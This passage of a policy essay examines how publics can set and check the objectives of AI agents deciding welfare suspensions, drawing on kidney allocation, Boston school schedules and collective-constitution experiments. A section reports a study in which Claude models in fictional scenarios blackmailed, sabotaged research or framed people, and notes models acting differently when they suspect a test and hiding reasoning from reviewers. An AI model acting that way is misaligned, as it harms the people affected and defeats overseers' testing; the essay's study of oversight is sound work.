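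In February 2007, hundreds of people discussed this proposal at a hotel in Dallas. Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer, had an inherited disease that was slowly destroying his kidneys. He argued that the formula would penalize him for looking after himself well enough not to need a transplant until late in life, and would do the same to his daughters, who also had the disease. The committees dropped the proposal.

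The second proposal gave the best 20 per cent of kidneys to the patients likely to live longest and matched the rest to patients by age. According to Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), the federal government objected that this used age too explicitly and so broke the Age Discrimination Act.

The final version, which took effect in December 2014, dropped age matching for the other 80 per cent and went back to allocating mostly by waiting time. It also counted waiting time from when a patient began to need dialysis instead of from when she joined the list, because people with poor access to healthcare tended to join late. After that, the gap between racial groups in the monthly chance of a transplant narrowed greatly.

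The debate changed what the formula maximised and how it measured waiting. Patients also had more than a chance to comment. The rule-making body's current bylaws reserve at least a quarter of board seats for transplant candidates, recipients, donors and their families. But that is still a minority, and the argument about age ended with a legal objection as well as a moral one.

The participants also spent ten years on the balance between benefit and fairness, but Robinson found almost no discussion of geography in thousands of pages of records and a series of interviews. The country was divided into zones, and an organ generally went first to patients in the donor's zone. Of all the factors that shouldn't affect a patient's chance of getting a kidney, the zone mattered most.

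In November 2017, Miriam Holman, a patient in New York who urgently needed a lung, sued because the zones used to allocate lungs meant that one from nearby New Jersey could go to someone farther away. Within a week, the transplant network replaced the lung zones with circles around donors' hospitals, but the kidney zones lasted until 2021. People debating Carol's threshold could likewise overlook how the office chooses whose wages to check.

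### Boston's school start times

Boston consulted far more people over a much shorter period, but dropped its plan. The city's schools wanted teenagers to start later, because research links sleep to better results, and wanted young children to finish by 4 pm. They also wanted to spend less on buses. The school department held 17 meetings over 18 months, according to Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018). Officials said they had consulted about 10,000 parents, teachers and others. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which had won a city competition, then built an algorithm to find a schedule that met these aims.

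The seven-member school committee approved the policy unanimously on 6 December 2017. Parents then learned how it would affect their own schools. *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) reported that 84 per cent of the city's 125 public schools would get new start times. Some start times would move by as much as two hours, and some children as young as four would have to start at 7:15 am, according to the Boston Teachers Union's *BPS start time process showed little respect for parents students*.

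By 11 December, protesters had collected more than 5,300 signatures (adamg, 2017, *Angry elementary-school parents to descend on School Committee meeting en masse*). Parents pointed out that families would have to pay for more after-school care if young children finished school earlier. On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, shelved the plan because it had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended" (GBH, 2017, *Boston Public Schools reverses decision to change start times*). He had already admitted that the outreach "was not deep enough" (Dorchester Reporter, *Outcry over start times at BPS meeting in Mattapan*).

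The protest stopped the schedule but did not produce a new formula. The city kept its old start times, including the early ones for teenagers that the plan was meant to fix. The part of the algorithm that planned bus routes stayed in use, and *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* credits it with cutting the bus fleet by 7 per cent. Arthur Delarue, one of the MIT designers, later worked on start times for 133 schools in San Francisco, according to UVA Darden's *Optimization for school schedules*.

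Boston's families had mostly discussed aims, and more sleep for teenagers is easy to support until people learn who will have to get up earlier. The people debating the kidney formula saw a simulation of who would lose under it before anyone adopted it. Carol's office could likewise run each proposed threshold on last year's claims and publish how many people in each group it would have suspended, so that it doesn't first learn about the effects from a petition.

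### Models that vote for people

Lee and colleagues went further and let people build the formula themselves. They spent a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries. Its staff chose the recipient of each donation, often for convenience. Twenty per cent of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations, but a fairer distribution would mean longer drives.

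The researchers began with 23 participants from four groups: the charity's staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions of the form "Which of these two organisations should get this donation?" The options differed on eight factors, including travel time, the poverty rate in the area and the number of weeks since the last donation. Software used the answers to estimate how much weight the participant gave each factor. Participants could also write their own scoring rule. Fifteen participants got as far as choosing between the two versions, and ten of them thought the one the software had learned represented them better.

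For every new donation, each person's model ranks all possible recipients. The system combines the rankings with the Borda rule, which gives the last-placed option no points, the next one up one point, and so on. The charity's dispatcher sees the 12 highest-scoring organisations and makes the final choice.

The participants also had to decide whose ranking should count for more. On average, they gave the staff 46 per cent of the votes, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. An invented example with three recipients shows how much this matters:

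| Group | Votes | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Nearby pantry, shelter, distant pantry |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | Distant pantry, shelter, nearby pantry |
| Volunteers | 19 | Nearby pantry, distant pantry, shelter |
| Donors | 11 | Distant pantry, shelter, nearby pantry |

With these votes, the nearby pantry gets 130 points, the distant one 89 and the shelter 81. If each group had 25 votes and nobody changed their opinion, the distant pantry would win with 125 points to the nearby pantry's 100.

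In a test on past donations, the new algorithm spread food more fairly than the human dispatchers without making the drives less efficient. Most participants also thought the algorithm was fair, partly because they had helped make it. *WeBuildAI* reports that one volunteer trusted the charity less after she saw that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, the factors she cared about most.

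This is the clearest case of ordinary people setting the weights in a working formula. But the researchers built no model for the people who eat the food, because those people knew little about how deliveries worked and the charity had no contact details for them. Staff of recipient organisations represented them instead. If Carol's office copied this arrangement, housing advisers might vote on her behalf while the office held nearly half the votes.

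Something similar happened in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. Since August 2016, the county has used a tool that scores families' risk of child maltreatment when someone calls its hotline. The county presented the tool's development as a model of responsible governance. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) found that the "external stakeholders" in the county's official evaluation were mostly agency staff and professionals, along with advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. It also found that no official document mentioned the concerns that affected families had raised with researchers, even as ideas the county had rejected.

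*What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* objects to the whole approach, using the assignment of pupils to schools to argue that adding up individual preferences can hold back social justice. A parent can sincerely rank five bad schools and still have no way to ask for a good one. Carol could likewise help choose a threshold even though she wants a person to read her letter. Preferences are useful once people have agreed on the options, so the assembly or panel should come before the weights.

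### Where an agent's objective is written

Kidneys and food deliveries are allocated by formulas, and anyone with access can look up the weight given to each factor. The objective of an agent that reads letters is spread across several places. Part of it is in the office's written instructions, and part is in tendencies the model learned in training, before the office bought it. The objective also depends on the tests the supplier uses to decide whether a new version is good enough.

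The office can keep one part of the objective, the threshold for fraud, as a number in ordinary software. The agent would estimate the probability of fraud, and the software would compare it with 0.9. But the agent would still have to decide how to interpret an employer's letter, which no formula covers.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried to build the public's choices into a model's training. Anthropic already trained its Claude models with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge which of two responses is better. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic's list was replaced with one from 1,002 American adults, who contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes in Polis. Moderators removed duplicate, offensive, irrelevant or unclear statements, which left 275.

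The researchers ranked the statements by how strongly both groups Polis found agreed with them, and stopped at 95 distinct ideas because Anthropic's own list had 95. The cut-off was a cross-group score of 0.723, which meant that if the two groups liked a statement equally, about 85 per cent of each had to agree with it. Many more statements would have passed under a simple majority, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The researchers then rewrote the statements as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

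About half the concepts in the public's list matched Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and scored about the same in mathematics (85.6 per cent against 85.2) and general knowledge (72.3 against 72.4).

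So a company can train a model on principles the public chose without making it noticeably less capable. It is less clear whether the model follows those principles, because the researchers could not measure this directly. *C3AI* (2025) later noted that nobody had investigated how far such a model follows any particular principle. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. This is a serious gap for a benefit office because the choice between *w* and *m* is a conflict between two principles that nearly everyone accepts. A method that keeps only what both groups agree on will tend to leave out the question Carol most needs answered.

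In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI tried a different method. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each read 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four possible answers to each prompt. A model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80 per cent of the time, and most disagreements concerned political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories.

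OpenAI turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, it adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The participants had judged each answer without weighing one principle against another, and OpenAI did not check the final wording with them. In both experiments, the company decided what to do with the results. No government appears to have put an error weight chosen by the public into an agent.

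### How well training carries over

A benefit agent will receive letters that nobody anticipated when training it, so the objective the public chose has to hold in new situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested something similar on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*. In fictional scenarios, they gave a model a strong goal and a chance to pursue it by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. On average, the model misbehaved 22 per cent of the time.

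Training the model on thousands of similar scenarios in which an AI behaved well reduced its rate of misbehaviour only to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Conversations in which the AI advised a person facing a dilemma worked about as well as the largest set of examples with reasons, even though they contained roughly a twenty-eighth of the text and looked much less like the test. The model trained on these conversations also did better in a broader audit.

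The benefits of training on documents about Claude's constitution, together with good examples, lasted through later training, so a principle can survive when a supplier keeps developing its model. But the Claude 4 models' safety training was mostly ordinary chats, and it didn't carry over well to situations where the models could use tools. An office might test its agent by asking what it would do about late wages, get an excellent answer, and still see it suspend Carol once it had access to the payment system.

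In December 2026, another Anthropic team was less optimistic. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. It also reports that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so an official who reads an agent's stated reasons for a suspension may miss some of the real ones.

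The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues found methods that carried over in the situations they tested, while Lindsey described how such efforts often turn out. Neither tested whether a model keeps to a numerical trade-off across thousands of benefit claims. Their results suggest that an office should give the agent the reasons behind the public's choice as well as the rule, but they don't justify trusting the agent to follow the rule or the reasons.

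### How the choice gets lost

Suppose the office has a threshold of 0.9 and an agent whose scores are accurate. The supplier then replaces the model with a newer one that gives higher scores to claims with irregular wages. The 100 claims that used to score 0.6 now score 0.92. The register still shows a threshold of 0.9, but the office now suspends all 100 people, including the 40 who are honest. This happens without a vote, and perhaps without anyone at the office noticing.

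Suppliers do change their models' principles. In 2024, Anthropic added one idea from the public's 2023 list, about respecting disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. It replaced the whole constitution in January 2026. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) reports that the earlier constitution concentrated on explicit principles and guardrails, whereas the new one relies more on judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) credits Anthropic's staff, external reviewers and several Claude models for their contributions.

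The new version may well be better, and Kutasov and colleagues' results give some reason to think so, but a government that had chosen the old model for its principles would have had no say in the change. *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the document's hierarchy, with Anthropic at the top, then the businesses that deploy the model, then the people who use it. A benefit office would be in the middle, and Carol, whose letter the agent reads, would not be giving it instructions.

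Officials can also undo the public's choice by editing the office's instructions to the agent. An official with a backlog might add a line such as "If documents are unclear, treat the income as undeclared". This changes no published number, but it raises the score of everyone whose employer writes unclear letters.

Payment terms can override the weights even if the instructions stay the same. Suppose the supplier sincerely accepts that *w* is 9 and *m* is 1, but also earns a bonus for each suspension, as a contractor paid from savings effectively does in Medicare's WISeR pilot. If the bonus is worth *b* to the supplier in the same units, suspension looks better to it when

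*p* > (*w* − *b*) / (*w* + *m*)

A bonus of 4 lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5, so the supplier would want to treat people as if the public had voted for equal weights. A recovery target gives the officials who have to meet it much the same incentive.

### Publishing, testing and approving again

The first safeguard is to publish the agent's instructions and every change to them, as a full register entry would. *Our approach to the Model Spec* already describes OpenAI's Model Spec as a public reference point that people can use to understand and criticise the company's approach. But Murray-Rust and colleagues distinguish nominal transparency, where an organisation releases information, from effective transparency, where people can understand and use it. Few claimants would learn much from forty pages of instructions. Claimants could more easily use a sentence like "We will suspend one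 honest person only if we catch at least nine frauds by doing so".

They could also check it. If the office suspends only people whose probability of fraud is above 0.9, fewer than one in ten of those suspended should turn out to be honest, apart from chance variation. Last quarter, officials reversed 300 of the 1,000 suspensions at Carol's office, so if the office had promised a threshold of 0.9, it would clearly have broken that promise. Checking a random sample of suspensions would also find honest people who never complained. The check works whether a new model, an edited instruction or a bonus caused the breach, because it depends only on what happened to people.

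Its weakness is that it finds problems only after people have lost their money. Test cases can catch some of them earlier. Claimants would write the cases from experience, and the office would run them before using any new version of the agent on real claims. Carol's case might include two months' wages in one payroll period, her payslips and her employer's letter, and the expected result would be that the payment continues. A second case could leave out the letter, to show whether it affected the agent's decision. Someone who works nights could add a case in which a reply arrived a day late.

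Disagreements about the expected result would be useful too. If claimants think the agent should accept a text message from an employer and officials do not, they have found a question the council can settle before anyone is hurt.

A handful of test cases isn't enough. An agent that wrongly suspends one honest person in 20 would pass a test of 20 honest people's cases about 36 per cent of the time, but a test of 100 less than 1 per cent of the time. The office should also run each case several times.

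AI companies already test in this way. OpenAI has compared how well newer and older models follow its Model Spec on a set of difficult prompts, and plans to add cases from real use, according to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. Anthropic has released tools such as Bloom, which generates tests for any behaviour a user describes, according to its *Alignment Science Blog*. A tenants' group with some technical help could use such a tool to turn 20 real stories into several hundred cases. The important difference from the companies' own tests is that the group would decide what counts as a pass.

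The supplier shouldn't see all of the test cases. Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on scenarios close to a test could improve its score on that test without improving its behaviour in separate audits. An auditor could keep half the cases secret and replace them regularly. Models may also behave differently if they suspect a test, so the cases should look like ordinary files, ideally old claims with the names changed, and go through the same software.

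The last safeguard is to require a new approval when the objective changes. Asking the council to vote on every corrected typo would be absurd, so the office would need to sort changes by what they could affect:

| Change | What has to happen before the agent uses it |
|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model | The auditor reruns every test and checks the scores against old claims with known results |
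| An official rewords an instruction | The office publishes the old and new wording, and the auditor reruns the tests |
| The agent fails a test that it used to pass | The office keeps the old version or asks the council to accept the failure |
| The error weights, threshold, recovery target or supplier's payment changes | The council votes again, after hearing from claimants |
| Nothing has changed for two years | The agent's permission to suspend payments ends unless the council renews it |

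To make this possible, the contract has to require the supplier to give notice of an update and keep the old version running until the auditor has finished. Running the old version would cost money, and it could be risky if the update fixed a security problem. In that case, the office could install the update immediately but let officials decide all suspensions until the tests were complete.

The two-year limit is meant to let people correct mistakes in the original choice. Holman's lawsuit exposed a problem that ten years of careful debate had missed, and that problem would have remained if nobody could reopen the kidney formula. Claimants who win a threshold of 0.9 may later discover that the agent's real fault is somewhere else, or other residents may persuade the council that too much fraud is getting through. Either group should be able to change the objective, as long as it does so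 in public.

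## Can contestation keep up with the speed and volume of AI agents?

A benefit office's agent can read Carol Hayes's reply and stop her rent money faster than an official can open her file. Her appeal takes weeks, and a citizens' assembly takes months. Pessimists conclude that procedures designed for human officials can't restrain software that makes thousands of decisions a day. Optimists reply that Carol can use AI too. A chatbot can explain the office's letter, find the deadline and draft her appeal in a few minutes, so far more people might challenge decisions than now, when often about one in ten do.

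Both could be right, in which case the office would stop more payments and receive more appeals, and someone would still have to decide those appeals.

### When appealing becomes cheap

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for signs that agentic flooding is already happening. They define it as AI agents straining a public service by causing a surge in the number or complexity of requests. They count ordinary chatbots as agents.

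Researchers searched 12 countries for services where AI may have changed demand, using AI to find and check candidates. They kept a case only if AI could plausibly have made requests easier, demand had changed, and the government or another reputable source had attributed the change to AI. Of 2,288 candidate services, 84 potential cases in 11 jurisdictions met these criteria.

In 87 per cent of these cases, people had used language models to write legally sophisticated text and handled the rest of the process themselves. Requests had become more complex in 90 per cent of the cases and more numerous in 60 per cent. Some letters to German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, ran to over 4,000 pages.

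The study includes only surges that somebody blamed on AI, so it can't show how common flooding is or how much of it AI caused. Some of these surges began before ChatGPT came out in 2022, and the effects so far look moderate. But Boughey (2026) also reports in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies.

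Schmitz and colleagues think the services most exposed to a flood of requests are those where a successful request is worth a lot of money and a complicated procedure has kept people away, such as court claims and tax returns. Benefit appeals seem to fit this description. Governments sometimes rely on people staying away. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, bases its benefit budgets on how many people have claimed in the past. Some of such a flood may therefore be people finally asking for what the law already entitles them to.

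### Germany's social courts

Some German social courts had 55 per cent more cases in 2025 than the year before and largely blamed AI-generated claims, according to Schmitz and colleagues. The president of the Federal Social Court has warned that urgent cases prepared with AI could block the justice system (Rath, *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*, 2026).

Official figures make this look less like a collapse. Hessisches Landessozialgericht's *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026* (2026) shows that new cases in Hesse's social courts rose by almost 20 per cent in 2025, to 20,330, and were 46 per cent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. But the same courts received 27,879 cases in 2018, before chatbots could write lawsuits. In North Rhine-Westphalia, social court lawsuits rose by 9.3 per cent in 2025 but were still below their 2021 level, according to Justiz NRW's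 *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026).

Judges have a stronger complaint about the length and quality of the submissions they receive. The Hesse court describes long AI-written submissions that fail to address what the person wants, and judges still have to read them.

There are also possible causes other than AI. Hesse's court points to the rising cost of living, and expects welfare reforms to bring more disputes. *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026) discusses a study of challenges to decisions by Germany's jobcentres, which pay basic income support. From January to July 2026, objections rose by 31 per cent over the same months of 2025, lawsuits by about 19 per cent, and urgent court applications by 125 per cent. The study suggests that growing hardship may partly explain the increases.

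Many of these challenges have merit. In 2025, between a quarter and a third of completed objections led the jobcentre to correct its decision at least partly, as did about a third of lawsuits. About half of the successful objections succeeded because the administration had made a mistake or failed to do something. If the additional objections in 2026 are about as sound, they will have corrected thousands of errors that would otherwise have stood, but if most are baseless and written by AI, people with good cases will wait longer. It is too early to tell which will happen. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that AI had improved claimants' chances in the social courts.

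### Whom a fee would stop

A government facing a surge in requests can discourage them or increase its capacity to handle them. Schmitz and colleagues expect either approach to work in most cases. But an office can introduce a fee, an in-person appointment or a limit on submissions almost at once, whereas redesigning a service can take years. In 14 of the 84 cases, governments had already made requests harder to submit. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, and Hesse's top social judge wants to reconsider whether social court cases should be free.

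The fastest responses also damage fair access the most. In a hypothetical example, an office charges £50 per appeal. A claims company files 1,000 appeals, expects to win £1,000 each in a fifth of them, and keeps 30 per cent of the winnings. It earns an average of £60 per appeal, which covers the fee, so it keeps filing. Carol has an 80 per cent chance of recovering £600, which makes her appeal worth £480 on average, but she can't afford the fee because the office has stopped her money and she has only £15 in the bank.

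Refunding the fee if she wins wouldn't help, because she has to pay it first. Exempting people on low incomes would help, but they usually have to fill out another form to apply.

Longer forms have a similar problem, because they mostly deter people who don't use a chatbot, which can fill in thirty pages as easily as three. Requiring an in-person appointment does stop software, but it can also exclude people such as home carers who work shifts. Schmitz and colleagues warn that such obstacles most affect people who are poor, vulnerable or less comfortable with technology.

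The office could instead allow one open appeal per decision and verify who is filing it. This would stop a company or a prankster from submitting the same appeal 500 times, while still letting Carol file the one she needs. A short form with fixed questions and space for documents would prevent 4,000-page letters. The office would also need to accept appeals by phone or in person, because some people have no digital identity.

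Better help for appellants would also reduce the number of bad appeals. NRV (2026), a German judges' association, suggests that social courts offer simple digital access with assistance. A publicly funded assistant could ask Carol when her employer paid her, tell her to attach the letter, and draft her appeal without invented case law. It should be independent of the office, which has an interest in her giving up. She should also be able to ask a human adviser to check the draft.

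Advisers are scarce, however. Under Germany's legal-aid scheme, a lawyer gets €42 for advising a claimant and €102 for representing her in an objection, according to the welfare campaigner Harald Thomé, whom Sell quotes. Thomé wants higher fees, and he wants qualified advice centres to be allowed to represent people in court. AI could let each adviser help more people, but that would be a poor reason to stop funding them.

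### What a human signature is worth

Some officials answer the problem of speed differently, by promising that a human will check every decision. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as quickly becoming the default safeguard in American government. The US tax agency's pilot also relies on it.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that require or encourage human oversight. Green argues that people generally can't provide this oversight because they are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. The policies can then make matters worse by giving an agency an excuse to use a faulty system. If something goes wrong, the agency can blame the official who approved the decision, even if that official had little chance of catching the mistake.

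One problem is lack of time. If Carol's office had ten officials to approve 1,000 suspensions in an eight-hour day, they would have less than five minutes for each. An official could read a summary in that time, but could hardly compare two months of payslips with an employer's letter.

Experiments differ on how closely people follow AI advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that judges in one trial followed a risk tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time. In a laboratory study, participants changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Research from 2025 found that people frequently overrode the AI, and that some judges did better than its recommendations.

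So reviewers don't always rubber-stamp what they see. But an agreement rate is hard to interpret, because a judge who agrees with a tool 70 per cent of the time might have made most of the same decisions without it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) uses a more informative design. Military cadets and members of the public classified aircraft as their own country's or an adversary's, before and after seeing advice, some of it wrong, from an AI or a human analyst. Researchers can see how often people give up a correct answer because of bad advice, which is the failure that would hurt Carol.

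An agent that is usually right may be especially hard to check. If 95 of its last 100 recommendations were correct, an official who reads every document will rarely find an error to justify the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging an AI that they knew to be right most of the time, and concludes that it is not easy to help them in a meaningful way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their old habits, so a test in the first month could be misleading a year later.

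To be independent, a reviewer should reach a provisional decision from Carol's original documents before he sees the agent's score or summary. He should be able to restore her payment himself, and his career shouldn't depend on the head of debt recovery. He also needs enough time, so the office has to hire reviewers in proportion to the number of suspensions.

The office can measure how well reviewers catch mistakes by secretly adding old cases with known mistakes to their queue. Suppose they catch 5 out of 20. If the agent recommends 300 wrongful suspensions a day and reviewers catch the same share, they will still approve 225 of them each day, and those people will lose their money.

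Green would go further by requiring an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would review both before the agency could go ahead. This uses scarce human attention much better than thousands of hurried sign-offs, because the public can consider the system's purpose as well as individual mistakes.

### Can AI speed up deliberation?

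Public review is slow, though, and an office may change its agent's instructions every week. AI might shorten the discussion. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher whose test of valid rules inspired many citizens' assemblies.

Each member of a small group, usually of five, privately writes a paragraph about a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system uses these predictions to simulate an election among the drafts. The members then rank the best drafts themselves and criticise the winner, and the system uses their criticisms to write new versions. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

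The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. In one of them, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator and preferred the machine's 56 per cent of the time. The lead is modest, and the mediators were participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, not professional facilitators. The machine's statements were also longer, but group members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

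In three further sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the original in 64 to 68 per cent of cases. Their opinions also moved closer together, which didn't happen when people only exchanged views. The researchers replicated the main findings in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample.

The benefit office could use something similar to ask 100 residents and 50 claimants about a new instruction within a day. But choosing an error weight is harder than agreeing on a statement about the voting age, because it requires evidence about what happens to people at each threshold. A quick answer would be of little use if nobody had questioned the office's staff.

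Scholars also disagree about whether agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes the researcher Volpe's objection that Habermas never meant discussion to be steered towards consensus. Mouffe's objection to consensus also applies here.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI mediator's first statements gave minority views weight roughly in proportion to their numbers, and that the revised statements gave them more. It adds that an organiser can change the voting rule to strengthen minority views. This could protect claimants, but it also lets the organiser control how much claimants' views count, so an office shouldn't run the mediator for a discussion of its own agent.

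Even with a fast mediator, people still have to read, write and come back. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore explores AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. Carol's representative could comment on every new instruction while she was at work, but it would have to guess her opinion on things she had never considered. Lafont fears that citizens would have to trust an assembly's conclusions blindly, and Carol would be trusting her representative's conclusions even more blindly.

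Many people may not want AI involved in public discussions. For *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people in Germany. Each person read about six tasks in running a public discussion, three done by a human and three by an AI, and rated their interest in taking part. The average rating was 3.95, and interest was 0.30 points lower for the AI versions. People were particularly hesitant about AI summarising arguments and combining opinions, which is most of what the Habermas Machine does.

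The effect is small, about 0.15 standard deviations, and people may come to like a system once they have tried it. But people who considered AI risky were put off more, while those who saw large benefits were not put off. This is a serious problem when the discussion is about a government AI agent, because an AI mediator could drive away people who distrust the agent. It would be safer to keep human facilitators, use AI to prepare drafts and translations, and offer a version without AI to anyone who asks.

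### A thousand payments a day

Review and deliberation don't help if the agent does most of its damage before anyone finishes them. Suppose an agent stops 1,000 payments a day, 300 of them wrongly. One in ten people appeals, the office can decide 100 appeals a day, and each appeal takes 60 days. By the time the office decides the first one, the agent will have stopped 60,000 payments, 18,000 of them wrongly.

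If chatbots then made it easier to appeal, the share of people who do so could rise to 30 per cent. The office would receive 300 appeals a day but still decide only 100. After another 60 days, 18,000 appeals would be waiting, and a new one would take 180 days, three times as long as before, unless the office added reviewers.

The office would also be slow to learn from appeals, even if 20 wins on the same ground forced it to review its rule. Suppose late wages cause 10 of the wrongful suspensions each day, one of those 10 people appeals, and four in five such appeals succeed. The office would reach 20 wins on day 85, after 850 people had lost their money for the same reason.

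Four measures could limit the damage in the meantime. Here is what each would do on its own in the first 60 days, with one in ten people appealing:

| Measure | People without their payment | Honest people among them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60,000 | 18,000 |
| Payments resume for anyone who appeals | 54,000 | 16,200 |
| The agent starts with 1 per cent of its planned suspensions | 600 | 180 |
| A cap of 300 suspensions a day | 18,000 | 5,400 |
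| An auditor suspends the agent after a week | 7,000 | 2,100 |

**Pausing the effect** would matter most to Carol, because she could pay her rent while she waited. In Germany, an objection generally doesn't stop a jobcentre's cut from taking effect, so a claimant who can't wait has to ask a court for urgent help. In 2025, Hesse's courts took an average of 1.2 months over urgent cases and 20.7 months over lawsuits, according to Hessisches Landessozialgericht. Pausing cuts automatically might prevent some of the urgent cases judges complain about.

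But as the table shows, a pause granted only on appeal doesn't help the nine in ten people who don't appeal. The office could instead keep paying everyone until an independent reviewer had looked at their case, much as *Goldberg v. Kelly* required a hearing before welfare payments stopped. It would keep paying 700 people with undeclared earnings for every 300 honest ones. This is worthwhile if leaving an honest person without money for 60 days is more than about 2.3 times as bad as paying a dishonest one for 60 days. The council could reasonably make exceptions, such as when there is strong evidence of organised fraud.

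A staged rollout prevents far more harm than the other measures in the table. With only ten suspensions a day, officials could check every one thoroughly and wait for the first appeals before expanding. The checks would be needed because officials could easily miss a rare fault if they relied on appeals alone. If late wages caused one suspension in 100, about six of the first 600 people would be affected, and more likely than not, none of them would appeal. The office should repeat a shorter version of the rollout whenever the supplier replaces the model.

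**A cap on volume** limits how many decisions the agent can make instead of how many appeals people can file. A sensible daily cap is the number of appeals the office can decide in a day divided by the share of people who appeal. If the office can decide 100 appeals a day and one in ten suspensions is appealed, the agent could make 1,000 suspensions a day. If chatbots raised the share appealed to 30 per cent, the cap would fall to about 333. An office that wanted more suspensions would have to pay for more reviewers.

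The office could raise its limit under this formula by making appeals harder, so the legislature should set a minimum appeal share for the calculation and adjust it only upwards. A cap would also let some real overpayments continue, and the office would have to decide which cases to pursue first.

The power to switch off the agent is for faults that all other safeguards miss. Suppose the office has promised that at most 5 per cent of the agent's suspensions will be wrong. An auditor checks 50 random suspensions from each day and can switch the agent off if eight or more are wrong. If 30 per cent of suspensions were wrong, a day's sample would reach that threshold about 99 per cent of the time. If exactly 5 per cent were wrong, it would do so by chance only about once in 300 days.

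The auditor would need about a week to contact employers and check documents, which is why the table still shows 7,000 people without their payments. Switching off the agent wouldn't restore their money, so the order should also require payments to resume for everyone affected by the fault. The office should have to convince the auditor that it has fixed the problem before it restarts the agent.

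An office can switch its agent off only if it can work without it. If it has let its experienced caseworkers go, switching the agent off could delay new claims and leave other people without rent money. A government that wants to keep this option therefore has to keep enough staff who know how to do the job.
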